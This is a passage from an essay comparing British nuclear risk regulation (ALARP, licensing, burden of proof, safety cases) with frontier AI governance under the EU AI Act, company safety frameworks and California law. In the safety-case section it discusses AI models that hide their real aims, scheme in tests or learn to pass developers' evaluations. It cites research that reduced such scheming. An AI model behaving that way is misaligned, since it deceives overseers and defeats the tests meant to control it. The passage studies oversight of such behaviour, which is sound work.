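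| Consistent with the nuclear waste guidelines | 1 in a million billion a year | 8 in a million a year |
| The same, counting future generations | 1 in 10 billion trillion a year | Under 1 in a trillion a year |

The limits differ so widely because they rest on different values. Growiec and Prettner count the benefits of AI, but Kent does not. He accepted that this could make his limits too strict, since an experiment might lead to a discovery that saved many lives. No developer could show by testing that a system met his limits, so they would act as a ban until somebody could show from a well-supported theory that the system could not cause extinction.

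The forum post *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* sets no numerical limit for AI. Its author worries that one would lead companies to submit "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments", and considers abundant caution more important than accurate estimates. The worry is sensible for the strictest limits, which are so far below anything measurable that a company could claim to meet them with little risk of being proved wrong.

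The limit of 0.28% is at least within the range that people argue about. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is slightly above it, and the AI experts' 3% is well above it. The comparison is rough because Growiec and Prettner's limit applies to an immediate risk and might be higher for a later one.

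## Who sets the limits and who must prove they are met

The proposed limits on extinction risk rest on different values, so better measurements of AI systems would not settle which one is right. Somebody has to choose a limit on other people's behalf, and somebody has to check that companies meet it. In British nuclear safety these are separate jobs, and the operator has to satisfy an independent regulator before it can start building.

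### Why HSE left the final choice to Parliament

HSE thought that the public, as well as experts, should help decide whether a risk is tolerable. Once society regulates a risk, the people exposed to it no longer choose for themselves whether to run it. A government can also move a risk to another group or to future generations. Some citizens will object to an activity on ethical grounds or doubt its benefits, and engineers have no special authority on either point. HSE concluded that a country can settle such questions only as it settles other large transfers of benefits and burdens, through public discussion, elected institutions and the courts.

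The public inquiries into Sizewell B and Hinkley Point put the regulator's figures before an independent lawyer and let the public challenge them. The Hinkley inquiry led to the benchmark for new stations, but HSE wrote the limits itself. Parliament's role was to decide whether the country should have nuclear power, given the risks that HSE described.

HSE also had some protection from the industry and from ministers. In 1992 a separate Health and Safety Commission made policy. Its members represented employers, employees, local authorities and the public. The Commission appointed the three people who formally made up HSE, but the law barred it from telling them whether to license or prosecute in a particular case. Companies could therefore influence the general rules through the Commission, but not decisions about their own plants. A Secretary of State could still direct HSE on a specific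 matter. The Commission has since merged with HSE, and ONR has taken over the nuclear work.

### When the people at risk live in every country

Parliament could speak for most of the people a British reactor endangered, but no legislature can speak for most of the people endangered by an AI system that could start a pandemic. The United States Congress could set a limit for American developers, but it represents only about 4% of the world's population. Americans would also receive a large share of the profits, jobs and tax revenue, so they might reasonably accept more risk than people elsewhere. HSE's example of a dam that endangers one group and serves another has the same problem on a smaller scale.

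Nuclear regulators deal with risks that cross borders mainly by talking to one another. HSE described regular discussions in the International Atomic Energy Agency, in the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency and with individual countries, which helped bring British practice up to agreed international standards. These talks spread good methods among experts, but they do not give people in other countries, such as France, a vote on British reactors.

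The Espoo Convention of 1991 goes a little further. Member governments must notify and consult other members about projects, including nuclear power stations, that are likely to cause significant environmental harm across a border. The government must take the other countries' comments into account, but they cannot veto the project. A similar duty for AI would at least make a developer's home government hear from people at risk in other countries. Since an AI accident could harm people anywhere in the world, that government would have to consult every country.

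A government with a large market can also impose conditions on foreign companies. The European Union can bar a company from selling a model to the EU's 450 million people. This gives a company that wants European customers a strong reason to comply, but it offers little protection against a model that the company uses only internally, or against one that escapes.

Governments could instead agree on a common upper limit for worldwide harms and leave national regulators to enforce ALARP below it. This division makes sense because the limit concerns everyone, while judging a particular safeguard requires detailed knowledge of the company. The voting rule would be hard to choose. If any country could veto a limit it thought too loose, the most cautious one would decide for the world. But a country with a leading developer could stay outside if the limit bound only the countries that consented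 to it.

Future generations cannot vote under any of these arrangements. British nuclear policy partly makes up for this with a rule. According to HSE, the industry has aimed since its early days to protect people in the foreseeable future at least as well as people today, and has thought it inappropriate to give harm to their health less weight just because it comes later. An AI regulator could adopt the same rule without first agreeing on how many future people there will be.

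### Permission at each stage

The nuclear regulator's main tool is the site licence. A company needs one before it can begin construction, and its conditions give the regulator control over later steps. HSE described three of these controls: some operations need the inspectors' *consent*, some continuing activities require the company to describe its arrangements and get an *approval*, and the inspectors can issue a *direction* ordering the company to do something. The controls apply during design, construction, testing, start-up, operation and dismantling. The company remains responsible for safety throughout, except where a direction has made a decision for it.

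Inspection continues once the reactor is running. In 1992 each large site usually had its own inspector, who aimed to spend at least a quarter of their time there. The company had to record every unauthorised release of radioactivity, however small, and HSE published the incidents every three months. Reactors shut down periodically for maintenance and could not start again without consent. The inspectors assessed any significant modification the company proposed in the same way as the original design.

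To run a station beyond its agreed period, the operator also had to carry out a long-term safety review. The review examined whether the plant was still as safe as its designers had intended, whether any part would limit its life, and how it compared with modern standards. If an old reactor fell short of those standards, the operator had to justify running it for longer. HSE expected every plant to close eventually, either because the inspectors required it or because the owner wanted to avoid the cost of further improvements.

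A licence for frontier AI could have similar hold points before a large training run, before staff use the model for the company's own work, and before release. New tools or further training would count as a modification. A review every few years would come much too late, since many models would be obsolete by then, so reviews would have to take place after changes to the model as well as at fixed intervals. Some companies have already made commitments of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's assessment of twelve companies' safety policies, gave Anthropic full marks for tying its capability tests both to fixed intervals and to increases in computing power. The South Korean company Naver promised tests every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less on this point.

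The case for a licence is strongest when the harm would be irreversible, because a prosecution afterwards cannot undo it. Licensing slows companies down, and it could protect established companies, which can afford the paperwork, from new competitors. A regulator could limit these drawbacks by licensing only training runs and models large enough to make catastrophe a serious concern.

### Who has to prove what

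British law also puts much of the burden of proof on the company after something has gone wrong. When a company is accused of failing to do what was reasonably practicable, the prosecution must first prove that the company's work exposed somebody to a risk, as the House of Lords confirmed in *R v Chargot* (2008). Section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 then requires the company to prove, on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

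Requiring a company to prove that it took all reasonably practicable precautions is unusual in criminal law, where the prosecution normally has to prove everything. The Court of Appeal upheld the rule in *R v Davies* (2002), partly because the company knows what precautions it considered and why it rejected them. This reasoning fits AI developers well because they have the test results, monitoring records and cost estimates for each safeguard, while an outsider may have none of these.

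Section 40 requires a company to defend its choice of precautions, not to prove that its risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year. An AI developer could defend its precautions without estimating the chance of a disaster.

A limit on the risk itself is harder to enforce in this way, because testing cannot confirm a risk that low. The rule on who must prove what, and how, could therefore matter more than the number chosen for the limit. If the regulator had to prove that a model exceeded the limit, most dangerous models would go ahead, whereas requiring developers to prove by testing alone that their models met it would block every model.

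We can work out how sure a regulator should be before it gives permission. Suppose that approving a dangerous model by mistake would be *k* times as bad as refusing a safe one. The regulator should approve the model only if the probability that it is safe enough is above:

k / (k + 1)

If a wrong approval and a wrong refusal are equally bad, the regulator needs to be only 50% sure, which is the standard of proof in section 40. If the wrong approval is nine times as bad, the regulator needs to be 90% sure, and if it is 999 times as bad, 99.9% sure. A standard that suits a prosecution over a factory accident is therefore too low for deciding whether to release a system that could kill millions of people.

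### Safety cases

A nuclear operator makes its argument in a *safety case*, which British regulators formally introduced for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The paper uses the Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Besides presenting test results, the company must explain why they support its claim. Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in *Goal Structuring Notation*, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it, and the evidence at the bottom.

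*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that AI developers use safety cases so that they can explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training, or to deploy. It defines "safe enough" as not posing unacceptable risks. A system whose risks are merely tolerable would meet that definition, so an AI safety case would also need to cover the continuing duty to reduce risk if it were to meet the requirements of ALARP.

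*Clear, Compelling Arguments* finds that most work on AI safety cases differs from established practice in a more basic way. AI researchers have tended to argue, just before release, that their tests have found no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft engine makers, by contrast, reduce risk through decisions throughout the design, and a test with a simulated bird strike checks only part of that work. By the same reasoning, an AI developer should start its safety case before training and keep it up to date until it retires the model. The case would cover, for example, the choice of training data and whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder for people to follow.

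The paper sketches such a case for a frontier model. Its main claim is that the system does not lead to a catastrophic impact. The argument covers two dangers: a model that hides its real aims by behaving well, and a model that helps someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. For each, the developer explains what it did during development, does at deployment, and will do afterwards. A *hazard log* would record every identified danger and the action taken against it.

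*Clear, Compelling Arguments* also objects to splitting the argument into separate cases, such as one for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. But a regulator that gives permission in stages still needs a document to review at each one. Nuclear practice suggests a compromise in which the company keeps a single safety case and updates it before each decision.

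The usual complaint about safety cases is that companies write them to reach a conclusion they already want. Engineers call the result "paper safety", a thick document that changes nothing in the plant. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has similarly argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* replies that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk from the start. This is a fair answer if the developer starts early and lets the findings change its plans, but the developer still has a commercial motive to describe weak evidence as strong.

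Some researchers would therefore have reviewers read a *risk case*, an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, so the rejection is weaker evidence against using both. A second team rewarded for finding flaws in the developer's case could be especially useful in AI, where a capable model might have learned to pass the developer's tests.

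A safety case also needs an outside standard, because otherwise the developer would both write the argument and decide how good it had to be. Car makers have an international standard for electronic safety, and British offshore operators must produce safety cases under regulations from 1992. Frontier AI has few comparable standards or regulations, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that most standards for managing AI risk predate today's general-purpose models.

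OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that a new training method reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* suggests that the developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. But those percentages describe behaviour in tests, not a yearly chance of harm, so they cannot show which of the three regions in the British framework the risk falls into. For a worldwide harm, someone other than the developer should also have to agree that the result is tolerable. In the nuclear system, the operator's case must satisfy the regulator's assessors as well as the operator's own managers.

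### "As far as possible" in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act imposes a duty to reduce risk, but the EU institutions argued about how far that duty should go. The Commission's 2021 draft required providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argued that this wording was unworkable and that ALARP would be better.

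The evidence comes from medical devices, where European law used the same phrase. An international standard had treated that phrase as equivalent to ALARP. In 2010 the Commission objected, and a later European version of the standard required manufacturers to reduce risks without any "room for economic considerations". The organisations that certify devices then reported uncertainty about when a manufacturer could stop reducing risks. One piece of published advice told companies that wanted to consider costs to do so in a separate document.

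In practice, manufacturers could meet the duty by showing that their precautions were "state of the art". Fraser and Bello y Villarino found this term so vague that it was almost circular. They expected AI companies to adopt the largest developers' standards, which could fall. In January 2023 Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, to avoid losing ground to OpenAI.

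Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred ALARP because it makes the company compare costs and risks openly, and because the test is biased towards safety. They also thought this bias should grow with the size of the risk, which suits a technology with unlikely but very severe harms. One objection is that a company will resolve every doubt in favour of lower costs, whereas a duty that ignores cost at least sends a clear signal. They answered that the law should require caution when the facts are uncertain, and that regulators and the people affected should help to judge what is acceptable. They doubted that technical standards bodies, whose members come mostly from industry, had the legitimacy to do this alone.

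They argue convincingly against the Commission's wording, since no company can add safeguards for ever. But their case for ALARP depends on the second half of the proposal. In Britain, inspectors and courts can reject a company's claim that a safeguard would cost too much. The phrase "reasonably practicable" would have little effect where companies mostly certify themselves.

The final Act was a partial victory for them. The European Parliament had proposed that residual risk be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", with experts and outside stakeholders involved where relevant. The final text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires companies to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" but leaves out "reasonably" and the involvement of outside stakeholders. It also requires that the overall residual risk be judged acceptable, but does not specify who must judge it.

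*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting "acceptable residual risk" using ALARP and the legal principles of precaution and proportionality. If courts adopted that reading, a company could refuse a feasible safeguard whose cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, which the Act's wording does not clearly allow.

Article 9 covers high-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing. The most capable general-purpose models come under other parts of the Act, and their developers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Measure 4.1 of the Code's safety chapter requires a developer to state its criteria for judging whether each serious risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The criteria are normally measurable tiers based on what the model can do, though the developer may add estimates of risk. The developer must also justify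 the criteria and include a safety margin. Measure 4.2 allows the developer to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.

The Code therefore places a real burden of proof on the developer, which must explain itself to the EU's AI Office. But the Code sets no maximum probability of death or disaster. The developer proposes its own criteria and does not need a licence before it starts training.

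### The limits that companies set for themselves

The Code leaves the criteria to developers, so the companies' own policies matter a good deal. SaferAI scored the twelve policies from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Other members of the team checked the scores. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

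*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that companies did worse still on stating a risk tolerance. Only three scored above 10%.

| Company | Score for risk tolerance | Harm that the company describes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from fraud | Any probability |
| OpenAI | 16% | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Any probability |
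| xAI | 13% | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from misuse | Any probability; any tolerance for loss of control |
| Google DeepMind | Below 10% | "Heightened risk of severe harm" | A definition of either term; any tolerance for misaligned models |

A threshold of 100 deaths means little without a frequency. Under the British line, accidents that kill 100 or more people may happen no more than once in 10,000 years. A company that tolerated one every ten years could state the same threshold. SaferAI also found that no company had a process for setting its tolerance, and almost none mentioned outside advice or public opinion. The people at risk therefore had almost no part in deciding how much risk they should bear.

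These scores measure documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy suggests. SaferAI deliberately chose a demanding standard. It had also helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its policy. Different weights would change the rankings. But none of the twelve policies included a probability, and anyone can check that.

Developers also have to keep to a limit when it becomes inconvenient. SaferAI gave its highest score for promises to stop, 50%, to Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 committed it to pause training more capable models if it could not make its safeguards strong enough. The company replaced that policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), it dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

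A serious argument for Anthropic's change is that if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world could end up less safe. But this argument is about competition, and it applies however dangerous the model is. A British operator may not exceed a limit just because a rival has. A company acting alone cannot create the level playing field that HSE tries to maintain, which is a good reason for a government to create one.

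### Fines and audits

California has made company policies partly enforceable. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. For a developer that would lose £100 million by delaying a model for a month, the maximum fine for one violation is less than 1% of that loss.

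The rule also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer can much more easily break a commitment to a maximum risk than a statement that it "may consider" further safeguards. The draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version did not. SaferAI reports that a model xAI released between the two versions exceeded the draft thresholds for hacking. A British operator can't reduce its legal duty by writing a vaguer policy, because the duty comes from the statute.

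OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit the Californian and European rules. The foundation is still the company's own Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. This may well be true, but OpenAI can withdraw these extra practices, which are voluntary, more easily than it can escape a legal duty.

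Independent audits would help outsiders see whether companies keep their promises, but SaferAI found little provision for them. Only OpenAI and G42 described any outside check on their safeguards against misuse, and both left it optional. None of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with the findings of external evaluators, and seven did not mention internal audit.

An auditor needs a standard to audit against. If a company's framework promises only to keep risk "acceptable", the auditor can confirm that the company followed its procedure, but not that the public is safe. Nuclear assessors work from principles that the regulator has published, including numerical targets, and they can demand more evidence. If a law required audits of frontier AI without setting a standard, the audits would therefore show whether companies kept their promises, but not whether those promises were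 strong enough.

### What British law offers now

Britain has no law specifically for frontier AI. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill on the subject. That same month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

HSE applies existing law to AI within its field. In its published approach, it expects anyone who uses AI in a way that affects health and safety to assess the risk, including the risk from cyberattacks, and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable. This clearly covers a factory that lets an AI system control a robot, so the ALARP duty and the burden of proof in section 40 already apply there. It is doubtful whether they also cover a stranger's misuse of a model.

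HSE inspectors can also issue a *prohibition notice* under section 22 of the 1974 Act to stop an activity that they believe involves a risk of serious personal injury, without waiting for an accident. In theory, this power could extend to a training run, though using it that way would be a bold step. The developer could appeal to an employment tribunal, which would have to decide how dangerous the model was without a recognised code of practice or an agreed limit, and the developer would have had no legal duty to prepare a safety case.
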